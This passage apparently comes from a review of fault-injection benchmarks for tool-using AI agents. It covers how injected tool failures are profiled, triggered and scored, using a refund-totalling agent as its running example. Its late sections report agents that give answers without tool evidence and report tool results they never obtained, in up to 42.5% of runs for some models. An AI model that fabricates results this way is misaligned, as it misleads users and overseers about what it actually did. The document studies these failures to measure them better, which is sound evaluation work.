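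To check the classification, two senior researchers independently labelled 117 threads, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.93 for failure mode and 0.80 for persistence. These high values seem to describe agreement between the two researchers, which would show that the categories are clear but not how often GPT-4o chose the right one.

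The sample also contains only up to five threads from each category. The counts add up to 117 if each category is a combination of mode and persistence, and if combinations with fewer than five threads were included in full. In that case, the researchers checked just five of the 42,411 threads that GPT-4o had classified as non-failures. If 5% of the 42,411 were failures, the profile would be missing about 2,100 cases.

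### What the mined proportions leave out

Iannillo and colleagues note that the weights describe the mix of reported failures, not the rate at which calls fail. They also warn that GitHub issues over-represent lasting, reproducible faults. A user whose refund query times out once will probably try again and forget it, but if an update breaks the query for everyone, somebody is likely to report it. One report may represent thousands of failed calls or just one. For these reasons, they call the result a stress profile rather than a picture of normal operation.

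They do argue that its shape is plausible, citing a study of 520 software faults from 18 NASA missions. In that study, 61.4% of the faults were Bohrbugs, which recur reliably under the same conditions. This is weak support for a figure of 91.3%. The NASA study also counted bugs in code, whereas agents encounter failed calls, many of which come from busy networks and overloaded machines.

Quiet faults are probably also reported less often than loud ones, since users have to notice an error, such as a wrong total, before they can report it. The counts reflect activity on GitHub rather than use. Each server can contribute at most 200 threads, whether it handles a million calls a day or few people have installed it. Private business tools are not included.

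Even where the weights are right, the injected faults may not resemble the reported ones. The threads rarely record how wrong a reply was, so Iannillo and colleagues had to choose the degree of error themselves. To make an output incorrect, the injector replaces each word, with probability 0.35, with a random value of the same type. In the refund list, this would scramble about a third of the names, dates and amounts, which an agent might notice more easily than 100 missing rows. The injector has no faults for truncated or partial results, so it cannot produce the missing rows, and it has none for schema drift.

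Another choice is how many tools each fault affects. Every entry in this profile applies to all of a task's tools, so once the injector draws a permanent explicit error, every later call fails. In the refund example, the payments tool would stop working along with the orders tool. The injector could therefore turn a report that one tool rejects one date format into an outage of every tool. This leaves many agents with no working tool to switch to, which may have contributed to the 60% fall in task scores under this profile.

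### Planned faults and delivered faults

The faults that agents received also differed from the planned mix. Part of the reason is the schedule for intermittent faults, because an injector needs a rule that decides call by call whether such a fault is active. Iannillo and colleagues designed one with two states. On each call, a working tool becomes faulty with probability a, and a faulty tool recovers with probability d. Over many calls, the tool is faulty for a fraction a/(a + d) of the time. For each failure mode, they set this fraction using the number of intermittent reports, I, and the number of permanent reports, P:

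a/(a + d) = I/(I + P), which gives a = d · I/P

The threads contain no reliable information on how long bursts last, so the researchers fixed d at 0.3. For explicit errors, this gives a = 0.3 × 669/9,075, or about 0.022.

The formula sets a/(a + d), the share of calls that fail while an intermittent fault is present, equal to I/(I + P), the share of reports that describe an intermittent fault. But a fault that few people report could still break half of all calls while it lasts. The selection weights already make intermittent faults rare, so the formula counts their rarity twice.

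Intermittent explicit errors are even rarer in the released software, as the study's appendix explains, because the injector eventually discards a fault instead of switching between two states. Once it draws an intermittent fault, each call fails with probability a, and from the next call onwards the injector discards the fault with probability d per call. It therefore keeps the fault for an average of 1 + 1/d calls, or about 4.3. For an intermittent explicit error, a is 0.022, so the fault causes an average of 0.022 × 4.3, or about 0.1, errors, and in more than nine cases out of ten the agent sees none.

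Permanent faults have the opposite tendency, because the injector usually draws one on the first call of a run and it then fires on every later call. Of the 1,905 faults that fired, only 9 (0.5%) were transient or intermittent, although these types made up 8.7% of the weights. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about the brief faults for which retries are most useful, and Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that nine events are too few to characterize them.

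The balance among permanent faults also shifted. Permanent incorrect outputs had 12.5% of the weight but made up 28.9% of the faults delivered. Agents kept calling tools that appeared to work, so runs with this fault averaged 7.5 faulty calls, compared with 4.2 for permanent explicit errors. By chance, the injector also drew this fault in 74 runs, when about 53 were expected. Apart from such chance variation, the first fault in each run matched the weights. Because the number of faulty calls depends on both the profile and what the agent does after the first fault, a fair comparison of two benchmarks requires their logs of delivered faults as well as their profiles.

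### How far the mix can move a score

The ToolMaze results can be used to estimate how much the proportions matter. With the standard prompt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49% of tasks with a loud transient fault, 27% with a loud permanent one, 5.75% with a quiet transient one and 6% with a quiet permanent one. For MiniMax-M2.7, from the Chinese company MiniMax, the figures in the same order were 36.5%, 22.75%, 9.5% and 7.25%. The table gives each model's weighted average, calculated as above, for four mixes of these faults.

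| Mix of faults | Loud transient | Loud permanent | Quiet transient | Quiet permanent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, as in ToolMaze | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 21.9% | 19.0% |
| Mined from GitHub | 0.9% | 81.9% | under 0.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 20.2% |
| Hypothetical, mostly brief errors | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Hypothetical, mostly quiet faults | 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% | 9.1% | 10.5% |

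The mined row uses the MCP-Injector counts for explicit errors, incorrect outputs and minor mistakes, and leaves out the modes and intermittent faults that have no clear place in the grid. Its scores are nearly the same as those for equal shares. The two mixes look very different, but both give brief errors a modest share or less. When brief errors dominate, Claude's score almost doubles. The share of brief errors therefore has a large effect on the score, and GitHub reports are a poor way to measure that share.

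The ranking of the models can also change with the mix of faults. Claude leads in the first three rows and MiniMax in the last. This is not good evidence that MiniMax handles quiet faults better, because the two models differ by only 15 tasks out of 400 on transient quiet faults and 5 on permanent ones.

### Failure rates in production

Incident reports cannot provide a failure rate because they do not count the calls that succeeded. To measure one, an operator would need to log every call with its outcome, record how long each fault lasted, and check a sample of normal-looking replies for quiet faults. The rates in AgentCE-Bench and ReliabilityBench do not come from such data, and MCP-Injector's profile contains no operational rate. Sigdel and Baral note that ToolMisuseBench lacks realistic variation in network delays and in the service levels that providers guarantee, and they suggest calibrated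 delays for future versions.

Guo and colleagues measured a 44.4% success rate on ToolBench's APIs, counting both successes and failures. But the figure comes from one marketplace and combines every reason a call might fail, so it cannot serve as the rate for any one type of fault.

Researchers have good reason to set fault rates higher than they expect in service. If the orders tool fails once per thousand calls, an experiment needs about 100,000 calls to produce 100 faults. Raising the rate is harmless when each fault can be studied by itself, but at high rates faults overlap. If failures are independent, two given calls both fail about 3% of the time at a 17.5% failure rate, compared with one time in a million at a rate of one in a thousand. An agent in the benchmark may therefore often find the payments tool broken while still working around a broken orders tool, and do worse than it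 would with either fault alone.

### When an unrepresentative fault is still informative

The regression-test criterion from *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* also suits tools, because a fault that is easy to catch seldom stays in service for long. If an order service permanently scrambled a third of every reply, customers would complain and somebody would repair it. If the service instead cut lists off at 100 rows, the fault could go unnoticed for months.

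Testing an agent with an obvious fault is more informative when the agent misses the fault than when it catches it. If the refund agent accepts a list full of random amounts, it will probably also accept a tidy list with half the rows missing, but rejecting the random amounts shows little about how it would handle the tidy list. The same limit applies to the negative stock count that Zhu and colleagues give as an example of an implicit failure, because anyone who reads the number can see that it is impossible.

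Rare faults may deserve more attention than their frequency suggests. A refund that times out after the money has been sent might occur once in many thousands of refunds, so a fault profile weighted by frequency would almost never include it. But an agent that responds by sending the refund again costs the shop money each time, so the shop should test this case before it lets the agent issue refunds.

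Comparisons between agents can also be valid when the mix of faults is unrealistic. If one agent does better than another on every fault type, it will do better under any mix of those types. If each agent is better on some types, as with Claude and MiniMax, the ranking depends on the mix, so researchers should publish results for each type and let readers weight them by the proportions they expect in their own systems. Reweighting works only for faults that the benchmark injected. If a benchmark scrambled replies but never truncated lists, reweighting its results can't show how agents handle truncated lists.

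## When a fault strikes and whether the agent meets it

An injector needs a fault profile, which lists what can go wrong, and a trigger, the rule that determines which call fails. Suppose an experimenter plans to break the payments tool, but the refund agent gets its total from the orders tool and never calls the payments tool. The run is still a faulted run because the experimenter planned a fault for it, even though the agent never meets that fault. Exposure (how many times, if any, the agent meets an injected fault) therefore depends on the agent as well as the trigger.

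### The injector's steps

Injectors in most benchmarks follow much the same steps:

1. The injector intercepts the agent's call and reads the tool's name and inputs.
2. It tests the trigger. If the call doesn't qualify, the injector passes it to the backend and returns the reply unchanged.
3. If the call qualifies, the injector blocks it or alters the reply.
4. The injector applies the persistence rule, which determines whether later calls to the same tool will also fail.
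5. It logs the fault, so that researchers can check what the agent actually received.

The third step also determines whether the call takes effect. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an injector that wraps existing benchmarks of customer service and function calling. Its six loud faults stop the call from running, while its three quiet faults let the call run and change only the reply. A refund that times out in this benchmark has therefore never gone through, so retrying it is safer than it may be with a real service.

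Injectors can have bugs, so Kraishan ran a self-test on every task before collecting data. The test checked that clean runs contained no injected faults, that each fault fired exactly once and no earlier than planned, and that corrupting a reply did not change the underlying records.

### Triggers

The simplest trigger is a random draw on every call, as in AgentCE-Bench. Bench2Robust also uses random draws, and by default each call has a 40% chance of a fault, with at most five faults per run and two in a row on the same tool.

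The permanent faults that Iannillo and colleagues inject usually begin at the first call, so the agent may never see a tool work correctly. A refund agent that has received 200 rows might notice if a later list has only 100, but one that receives damaged lists from the start has no normal list to compare them with.

Kraishan lets the agent make some progress before injecting a fault. The fault fires on the first eligible call at or after step ⌊T/2⌋, where T is the number of user turns in the task. Agents can make several calls per turn, so this step comes before the middle of the run. The median fault struck at step 3, while the median reference solution has seven calls.

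The timing also varied by type of fault. Timeouts and corrupted values could occur on almost any call, and each had a median step of 2. Missing tools and schema drift could occur only when the agent called one particular tool, and each had a median step of 5. Since every run stopped after 15 calls, an agent had about 13 calls left after a typical timeout but only 10 after a typical missing tool. Comparing those two faults therefore partly compares early faults with late ones. Comparing timeouts with corrupted values is a fairer test of loud against quiet faults because both had the same median step.

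In RetryRealistic, each task specifies a tool and, optionally, text that must appear in its input. For example, the target might be a database query that contains the word "refunds". The fault fires on the first matching call, so every agent that makes this query meets the fault at the same point in the task, even if one has made two calls by then and another six. Sigdel and Baral likewise store a fault plan with each task and replay it the same way for every agent.

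If a task can be done without a particular tool, an agent can easily finish it without encountering a fault in that tool. In some Bench2Robust runs, the agent is supposed to switch tools. The injector picks one of two equivalent tools at random and blocks it for the whole run, but an agent that happens to start with the other tool never encounters the block.

ToolMaze solves this problem by attaching the fault to a group of interchangeable tools at a chosen point in the task graph. The first tool the agent calls in the group breaks, and the others keep working. If the orders and payments tools formed a group, the refund agent would meet the fault whichever it called first. In tasks with several branches, each branch can have one such fault.

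ToolMaze applies the fault on whichever valid route the agent takes, although an agent can still avoid it by skipping the step and answering from memory. This design is somewhat unrealistic. In a real shop, an agent could avoid trouble by choosing the more reliable tool first, but ToolMaze gives no credit for that choice.

### Why a fixed seed does not fix exposure

A seed is a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Two agents with the same seed can still meet different faults, because the seed fixes only the sequence of random draws. Suppose the draw for the third tool call produces a timeout. One refund agent finishes after two calls and never meets it. Another makes a third call to check the row count, and loses only that check. A third agent uses its third call to fetch the refunds, and loses the data it needs for the task. Iannillo and colleagues therefore describe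 their injector's decisions as deterministic only for a given seed and history of tool calls.

The same agent can make different tool calls on two runs, so a fault assigned by its position in a random sequence can hit a different call each time. Experimenters could reduce this problem by tying each random draw to the tool and the attempt number instead. For example, if the second call to the orders tool were set to time out, it would do so for every agent that made that call, but an agent that called the tool only once would never meet the fault.

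### How often planned faults fire

Three benchmarks show how often agents actually met the faults that experimenters had planned for them.

| Benchmark and fault | Faulted runs | Runs in which a fault fired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan, timeout | 384 | 379 | 99% |
| Kraishan, missing tool | 384 | 273 | 71% |
| Kraishan, schema drift | 384 | 284 | 74% |
| Kraishan, corrupted value | 384 | 374 | 97% |
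| RetryRealistic, all faults | 2,100 | 1,982 | 94% |
| MCP-Injector, mined profile | 450 | 395 | 88% |

The missing-tool and schema-drift faults trigger least often because they require the agent to call a particular tool. Kraishan chose that tool from the task's reference solution to make a call likely, but in more than a quarter of the runs the agent still didn't call it.

In RetryRealistic, no fault fired in 118 of the 2,100 faulted runs because the agent never made the targeted call. In MCP-Injector, 55 of 450 runs (12.2%) had no fault. In 29 of them, the agent made no tool call at all, which reflects its behaviour. In the other 26, the injector had drawn an intermittent fault that never became active, which is mostly chance.

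A fault can also fire without changing the tool's reply. RetryRealistic's partial-data fault fired in 307 runs, but in 84 of them the reply contained nothing the injector could cut or distort, for example because it was a single row. Kaynar and colleagues report results for all faulted runs, so their figures for this fault include these 84, in which the agent received an unaltered reply. A log should record whether the reply changed as well as whether the fault fired.

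### More calls, more faults

When each call fails independently with probability p, the chance of meeting at least one fault in n calls is:

P(at least one fault) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each call has a 10% chance of a fault, an agent that makes 5 calls meets at least one fault in 41% of runs (1 − 0.9⁵), and an agent that makes 20 calls does so in 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰).

Suppose these two agents each overcome 80% of the faults they meet and never fail for any other reason. Each call then has a 2% chance of ruining the run, so the first agent succeeds in 90% of runs (0.98⁵) and the second in 67% (0.98²⁰). The benchmark would rank the second agent well below the first, even though it might be making the extra calls to check its results, which would be useful against quiet faults.

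Call counts can differ by this much or more. In AgentCE-Bench without injected faults, models averaged from 134 to 454 steps per task. If each step makes one call, a 10% fault rate would cause about 13 rejections per task for the model with the fewest steps and about 45 for the model with the most. Yang and colleagues tested only one model with faults, so this difference doesn't affect their result, but it would distort the ranking if all 13 models they ran without faults were compared with faults injected.

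The purpose of the test determines whether the score should reflect differences in how many faults the agents meet. An agent that makes more calls in deployment will also meet more faults, so a company choosing between two agents may want the score to include this. A researcher who wants to know which agent responds better to a fault needs to measure the response separately from the number of faults.

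### All faulted runs or only exposed runs

When the agent never encounters the injected fault in some runs, researchers can analyse every run assigned a fault or only those in which the agent encountered it. Medical researchers face the same choice when some patients in a trial never take the drug.

Averaging over all runs understates a fault's effect if the fault does not fire in some of them. If a fault fires in 71% of runs and lowers the score by 20 points when it fires, the average falls by only 14.2 points (0.71 × 20). An equally harmful fault that fires in 99% of runs lowers the average by 19.8 points, so a reader could easily conclude that the second fault is worse.

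The dilution also favours agents that avoid their tools, because an agent that makes up an answer without calling any tool can't meet a fault and may look robust. But this analysis keeps the comparison fair in one important respect, because the experimenter chose which runs to fault before the agent did anything.

Analysing only the runs in which the agent met the fault removes the dilution but introduces selection bias, because the agent's own choices determine which runs are kept. This bias can make the fault look more or less harmful than it is. For example, if the missing tool is part of the reference solution, an agent that never calls it has probably already gone wrong. Dropping those runs leaves the more competent ones, and comparing them with all the clean runs makes the fault look less harmful than it is. Kraishan dropped the runs that never met the fault, keeping 1,694 of 1,920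 trials, and acknowledges that the agent's choices determined which trials remained.

When each call has a random chance of a fault, looking only at the runs that met one is more likely to overstate the fault's harm than to understate it. Agents often make many calls because they are struggling, and those long runs are the most likely to meet a fault. The runs that met a fault therefore include more that would have failed anyway.

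In MCP-Injector, the average task-completion score across all 450 runs fell from 8.08 without faults to 3.23 with them, a drop of 60%. In the 395 exposed runs, where a fault actually fired, it fell from 8.15 to 2.72, or 67%. The two drops are close because most runs were exposed. The score also fell in the 55 unexposed runs, from 7.61 to 6.93. Those runs were a selected group, and the agent had called no tools in more than half of them, so Iannillo and colleagues warn against treating them as a randomized control group.

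Zhu and colleagues publish a success rate over all of ToolMaze's runs and a recovery rate over exposed runs only, which lets readers see both. Their third measure, recovery cost, mixes the two:

RC = (1/N) Σ (E × C)

For each run, E is 1 if the agent met the fault and 0 if it did not. C is 0 for the shortest possible recovery and 1 for a failed one. A run in which the agent never met the fault adds nothing to the total but still counts toward N, just like a run with the shortest possible recovery. An agent that often gives up before reaching the fault therefore gets a better score on this measure.

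Researchers can avoid most of the selection problem by comparing runs that met a fault with clean runs that would have met one. To identify those clean runs, the injector can apply the same trigger, log the call that would have failed, and leave the reply unchanged. An agent can't react to a fault before it fires, so clean and faulted runs of the same task should look alike until then. This method works only for the first fault in a run, because later ones depend on how the agent responded to the first.

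### Unequal exposure across agent frameworks

That limitation matters for MCP-Injector's comparison of three agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. The plan-and-execute agent that comes with MCP-Bench met an average of 8.6 faults per run, while the agents built with LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK met 2.3 and 1.8. If the MCP-Bench agent loses more points than the LangChain agent, it may handle faults worse, or it may have met more of them.

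Keeping only exposed runs doesn't resolve this. Of each framework's 150 faulted runs, 15, 21 and 19 were unexposed, in the same order. Without them, the averages are about 9.6, 2.7 and 2.1 faults per run, which is just as uneven.

Adjusting the scores statistically for the number of faults would remove some of the difference the researchers want to measure, because that number depends partly on how the agent handles faults. Among exposed runs that finished, Iannillo and colleagues found that each additional fault was associated with a score 0.06 points higher, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The damage usually set in with the first fault. After that, an agent that kept trying met more faults than one that gave up, and perhaps collected a few more useful fragments.

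The number of faults met also can't explain the ranking by itself, since the OpenAI agent met the fewest but lost nearly as much as MCP-Bench's agent. Iannillo and colleagues treat the evidence for a framework effect as suggestive, because the effects of exposure and error handling are not fully separated.

### Fixing the number of faults

Kraishan's design avoids much of this by firing one fault per run. The 5-call agent and the 20-call agent each meet at most one fault, so extra checks no longer bring extra faults. Faults also can't overlap, so researchers can attribute what follows to a single event. But an agent may still not reach the fault, and the exposure rate for missing tools was 71%.

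The price is realism, because real faults often come in clusters. Kraishan notes that later calls behave normally, so recovery is possible by construction. For a timeout, this means that the first retry always works, and an agent that would retry a dead service forever looks no worse than one that would stop after two attempts. (The missing tool may be an exception, since Kraishan also describes it as the one fault that no retry can undo.)

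A cap on random faults has a similar effect. Bench2Robust by default allows at most two faults in a row on one tool, so a third attempt always gets through unless the tool is blocked for the whole run. At a 40% fault rate, an agent reaches the limit of five random faults after about 12 or 13 calls on average, and after that every unblocked tool works without faults.

Chen and colleagues varied these limits for a small model, Qwen3-4B, with and without training and notes on how to recover. The plain model passed 23.9% of tasks with at most three faults per run and none in a row, and 21.9% with at most seven faults and three in a row. With the training and notes, the pass rate fell from 52.2% to 41.8%, so their measured benefit shrank from 28.3 to 19.9 percentage points. One plausible explanation is that retries are more likely to work under strict limits, and the model with training and notes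 uses them better.

### Guaranteed recovery routes

A trigger determines when the agent meets a fault, but the agent's result also depends on whether there is a way around it. Chen and colleagues argue that random faults make it hard to tell skill from luck. An agent that blindly retries everything looks robust if the fault happens to clear on the next call, while a sensible attempt to recover may get no credit if the fault happens to persist.

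They therefore decide in advance what each run requires. In some runs, the original tool remains usable, so retrying can work. In others, one tool stays blocked and the agent may have to switch to an equivalent. In the rest, every useful tool stays blocked and the agent should stop and report the problem. They use this third kind only in training, because the graders of the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping. The other two kinds still involve some chance, since random faults also affect the tools that aren't blocked.

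Chance also affects results in RetryRealistic. Every task has an alternative route, but each retry has a 50% chance of clearing a transient fault. An agent therefore gets past the fault half the time with one retry and 87.5% of the time with up to three. Two agents with the same retry habits can get different results on the same task, and three runs per condition are too few to average out the difference for a single task.

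In ToolMaze, the simplest tasks have only one route, so an agent has no alternative when a tool on that route fails permanently. The right response is then to stop, which Zhu and colleagues count as recovery. If every task could be completed, the best strategy would be to keep trying until something worked. Chen and colleagues warn that training agents to persist could lead to excessive retries against real services, which may add traffic to systems that are already overloaded.

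## Scoring detection, recovery and false answers

Researchers need a rule for scoring how an agent behaves after it meets a fault. A refund agent that reports $4,600 as the month's total would fail under any sensible rule. The rules differ on less obvious cases, such as an agent that gets the total right on one run and wrong on the next, one that admits it has no figure, or one that gives a plausible figure without using the tool.

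### Comparing end states

Many tasks change files, bookings or other records. For these, Kraishan scores recovery by comparing the records at the end of two runs:

A(S_a, S_r) = (fields of S_r that have the same value in S_a) / (all fields of S_r)

S_a is the state after the faulted run, and S_r is the state after a reference run. A run counts as a recovery only if A = 1, meaning every field matches. Kraishan's reference run is a clean run by the same model on the same task, not the benchmark's own solution. This avoids attributing a failure to the fault when the model could not do the task anyway. However, a model that makes the same mistake in both runs also counts as recovered.

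The measure leaves out what the agent tells the user. Totalling refunds changes no records, so an agent that reports $4,600 leaves the shop's database in the same state as one that reports $9,400, and A is 1 either way. In Kraishan's results, 60.4% of runs with a corrupted value counted as recoveries, about the same as after a timeout, although agents often failed to notice the wrong value. The all-or-nothing rule can also be too strict, because an agent that words a message slightly differently in the two runs fails just as it would for a missed booking.

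### Repeating clean runs

The baseline for Kraishan's recovery rates is the 63.3% agreement between two clean runs of the same task. After a timeout, the faulted run matched the clean one 59.6% of the time. Because 36.7% of clean runs also fail this comparison, treating a single clean run as the correct result would wrongly count all 40.4% of mismatches after a timeout as failures to recover. The timeout might account for the difference of 3.7 percentage points, but a gap of this size is within ordinary run-to-run variation, since the 95% interval for the clean figure runs from 53.1% to 73.2%.

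The same is true of schema drift (59.2%) and corrupted values. Only the missing tool, at 39.9%, clearly lowered agreement.

Agreement between two runs can be low even when an agent is fairly steady. If an agent reaches its usual end state in 80% of runs and its other end states never match each other, two runs agree only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

The clean figure also varies by model, which can affect how the recovery rates should be interpreted. Clean runs agreed with each other in 84.4% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning and 41.7% for DeepSeek-V3. In faulted runs, their recovery rates were 68.3% and 42.1%, so Claude dropped about 16 points from its clean figure while DeepSeek did not drop at all. These figures come from slightly different sets of trials, and DeepSeek's clean runs disagreed so often that there was little agreement for a fault to reduce. Still,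 a reader who saw only the recovery rates would probably conclude that Claude handled faults better, even though much of its lead was already present in the clean runs.

Detection rates also need to be compared with a baseline from clean runs. Kraishan applied the language-model judge to clean runs too, and in 26.8% of those where the call had succeeded, it judged that the agent had treated the result as a problem. A detection rate of 30% on some fault would therefore be weak evidence that agents notice that fault. Detection scores can also be too low, because an agent that notices a problem but doesn't mention it is counted as having missed it.

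How much scores vary between runs depends on the benchmark. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one configuration on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a tool-calling benchmark. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks. Some of that spread comes from the grading, because the judge wrote new criteria for each run. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, measures the noise from full repeats and from grading alone. Across three full repeats, the standard deviation was 1.21 points for one model and 0.70 for another. When the judge graded the same fixed runs three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. Neither source of noise changed the ranking of the models.

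An agent's average score can stay stable across repeated runs even when its results on individual cases change, because gains on some cases offset losses on others. In *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, the average score over five repeats with one model had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. The agent passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Researchers who compare average scores with and without faults may therefore need only a few repeats, but those who match each faulted run to a clean run need to know how often the clean result changes between repeats.

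More repeats eventually stop helping. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separates the variance between tasks, σ_b², from the average variance between runs of the same task, μ_w. With n tasks and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

Var = (σ_b² + μ_w/R) / n

Repeats shrink only the second term. Even with unlimited repeats, the variance falls by a factor of at most 1 + μ_w/σ_b². For 16 models on 99 coding problems, this factor ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so repeats could narrow the interval by at most about 23% (1 − 1/√1.71). Zhou concludes that two or three runs are enough to estimate the noise, and that measuring that noise is the main reason to repeat runs. These results come from one set of coding problems at one temperature. Agents whose clean runs vary as much as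 Kraishan's may gain more from repeats.

### Dividing the faulted score by the clean score

A simple way to allow for differences in basic ability is to divide an agent's score with faults by its score without them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define fault robustness this way:

R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc_0, 1)

Acc_0 is the share of tasks the agent completes in clean runs, and Acc_fault is the share it completes in runs with injected faults. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

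The ratio doesn't show how good the agent was without faults. An agent whose success rate falls from 10% to 9% under faults scores 0.9, while one that falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.8. The shop would still want the second agent, because it completes eight times as many tasks under faults.

Capping the ratio at 1 also biases the average downward when scores are noisy. Suppose faults have no effect on an agent with a clean score of 60%, but its measured score under faults is 57% half the time and 63% the other half. The uncapped ratios are 0.95 and 1.05, which average to 1. The cap lowers the second ratio to 1 and the average to 0.975, so the agent appears slightly less robust than it is because the cap removes only the upward errors.

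Iannillo and colleagues divide the score with faults by the clean score separately for each pair of runs, using the judge's task-completion score out of 10. This keeps the task constant, but a low clean score makes the ratio unstable. If an agent scores 1 in the clean run and 3 with faults, the ratio is 3, although both answers are poor. When they used the ratio to compare a larger and a smaller model, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.39 to 0.37. That is very wide compared with the ratio of the average scores, which was only 0.40 (3.23/8.08).

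The same experiment shows that completion rates can miss a large drop in answer quality. A run counted as complete if it ended without timing out, hitting an unhandled error or reaching its step limit. Across the combinations of model and framework, completion rates were 95% to 100% in clean runs and 88% to 97% with faults, while the quality score fell by 60%.

### Succeeding on every run

A shop that uses an agent every month needs it to work every time. The measure pass^k captures this:

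pass^k = P(all k runs of a task succeed)

Gupta adopts the pass^k metric from τ-bench. It measures the probability that an agent completes a task in all k runs. Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of their runs. The first always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and never completes the other two, so its average pass^5 is 80%. The second has an 80% chance of completing any task, so its pass^5 is only 33% (0.8⁵) if its runs are independent. A shop could rely on the first agent by giving it only the eight tasks it can do.

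pass^k gives no partial credit. An agent that succeeds on four runs out of five gets the same score for that task as one that never succeeds, and an honest "figure unavailable" counts the same as a false total. Small samples can also make large differences. On Gupta's travel tasks without faults, one agent succeeded on 87.5% of single runs and on both runs 75% of the time. A single failure in eight runs (four tasks run twice) would produce exactly these figures.

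Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success:

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂_t − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, and p̂_t is the share of runs of task t that succeed. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that reports $4,600 on every run is therefore perfectly consistent. The measure also needs a reasonable number of runs. If an agent succeeds on a task half the time at random, two runs will give the same outcome half the time, so the task contributes 0.5 on average instead of 0. With K runs, the average is 1/K.

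ReliabilityBench combines repetition with two kinds of stress in what Gupta calls a reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of pass^k, with wording changed at level ε and faults at level λ

Setting ε = 0.1 replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders constraints, while ε = 0.2 adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through the request. The surface can show whether faults do more damage when the request is also awkwardly worded, which separate tests would not reveal.

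Gupta measured it only at k = 2, with three levels of ε and two of λ, which gives six points for each agent. Gupta reports that performance falls from 96.88% with neither stress to 84.0% with both, but also gives 96.88% as the success rate for unchanged wording across both fault levels, so it's unclear whether that figure describes the point with no stress.

Gupta also summarizes the surface by its volume, which is 0.900 for ReAct, an agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls, and 0.875 for Reflexion, which also reflects on its failures. The volume is defined over all values of ε and λ from 0 to 1, but the experiments stopped at 0.2. If the published figures are averages over the measured points, the difference between the agents comes from 3 pairs of runs out of 120. The volume also doesn't show whether an agent struggles with faults, with wording or with the combination of the two.

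### What the grader can check

All of these scores depend on a person or program judging whether a run succeeded. Kaynar and colleagues first asked two language models to sort 216 runs into behaviours such as retry loops, drifting from the task and fabrication. The models chose the same category for 67% of runs (κ = 0.58). The researchers then gave the models the right answers and asked them to grade each final answer as correct, fabricated or an honest failure, and agreement on the same runs rose to 94% (κ = 0.91).

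The categories probably explain much of the difference. An agent can retry a call, drift from the task and then fabricate an answer, so two careful judges may choose different labels for the same run. They can agree much more easily on whether two amounts match, such as $4,600 and $9,400. The simpler grading loses some detail, though. "Honest failure" includes runs that end with no answer, so an agent that ran out of steps gets the same grade as one that told the manager which data was missing.

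Kraishan's judge likewise agreed with the human coder better on whether the agent had treated a result as a problem (κ = 0.69) than on a three-way distinction that also separated agents that acknowledged an anomaly from those that explained it away (κ = 0.47). In 19 of the 32 disagreements, the human coded the anomaly as acknowledged and the judge coded it as explained away. Kraishan therefore based all claims on the two-way distinction.

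*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found that agreement is not the same as accuracy in tests with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, the injector changed an input in the agent's first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester. This corrupts the request rather than the reply, but the agent is in much the same position as with a quiet fault, because it asks about London and receives Manchester's weather.

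Three graders then scored the same runs. The first was code that checked the agent's tool calls and their inputs, any changes to records, and the values in the final answer. By this standard, the injected error raised the share of wrong runs by 22.0 points, from 52.4% to 74.5%. With the second, a panel of three language models, the increase was 2.5 points, with a 95% interval that included zero. With the third, a simple text match, the share fell by 3.2 points. A researcher using only the language-model panel could have concluded that the error did almost no harm.

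The judges had little to check against, because the benchmark's reference answers described the tasks, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", without giving the correct temperatures. Three human annotators worked from the same descriptions and agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.88), but their majority verdict differed from the code's in 18 of 85 runs. Gurram compared these cases with the tools' true outputs, which supported the code in 16 and the annotators in none, with two unclear. High agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless they can see the correct answers.

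Scoring with code can also miss good behavior. Gurram's version requires the correct calls, inputs and values, so it marks an agent wrong even when the agent notices the wrong city and reports the problem.

### Answers without tool evidence

In eight of Gurram's 18 disputed runs, the agent described a plausible result without running any tool. Across the 13 models tested, the share of runs in which the agent reported tool results it had never obtained ranged from 0% to 42.5%. Much of this came from the software around the models, so such a rate reflects the software as much as the model. If a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same message, the software accepted the answer and ended the run before making the call.

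The live-server experiment by Iannillo and colleagues has a related problem, because its judge scores task fulfilment separately from appropriate tool use. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilment but 1.2 for tool use. The conversions may well have been right, since the formulas are common knowledge. But a refund agent cannot know last month's total without the shop's records, and a judge that sees only a confident, well-organized answer may also give an invented total a high score.

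To see how much this mattered, Iannillo and colleagues recalculated fulfilment, giving no credit to runs with a tool-use score below 2. The average fell from 3.37 to 2.83 (16%) under faults and from 8.07 to 7.70 (about 5%) in clean runs. With this correction, the drop in fulfilment caused by faults rises from 58% to 63%.

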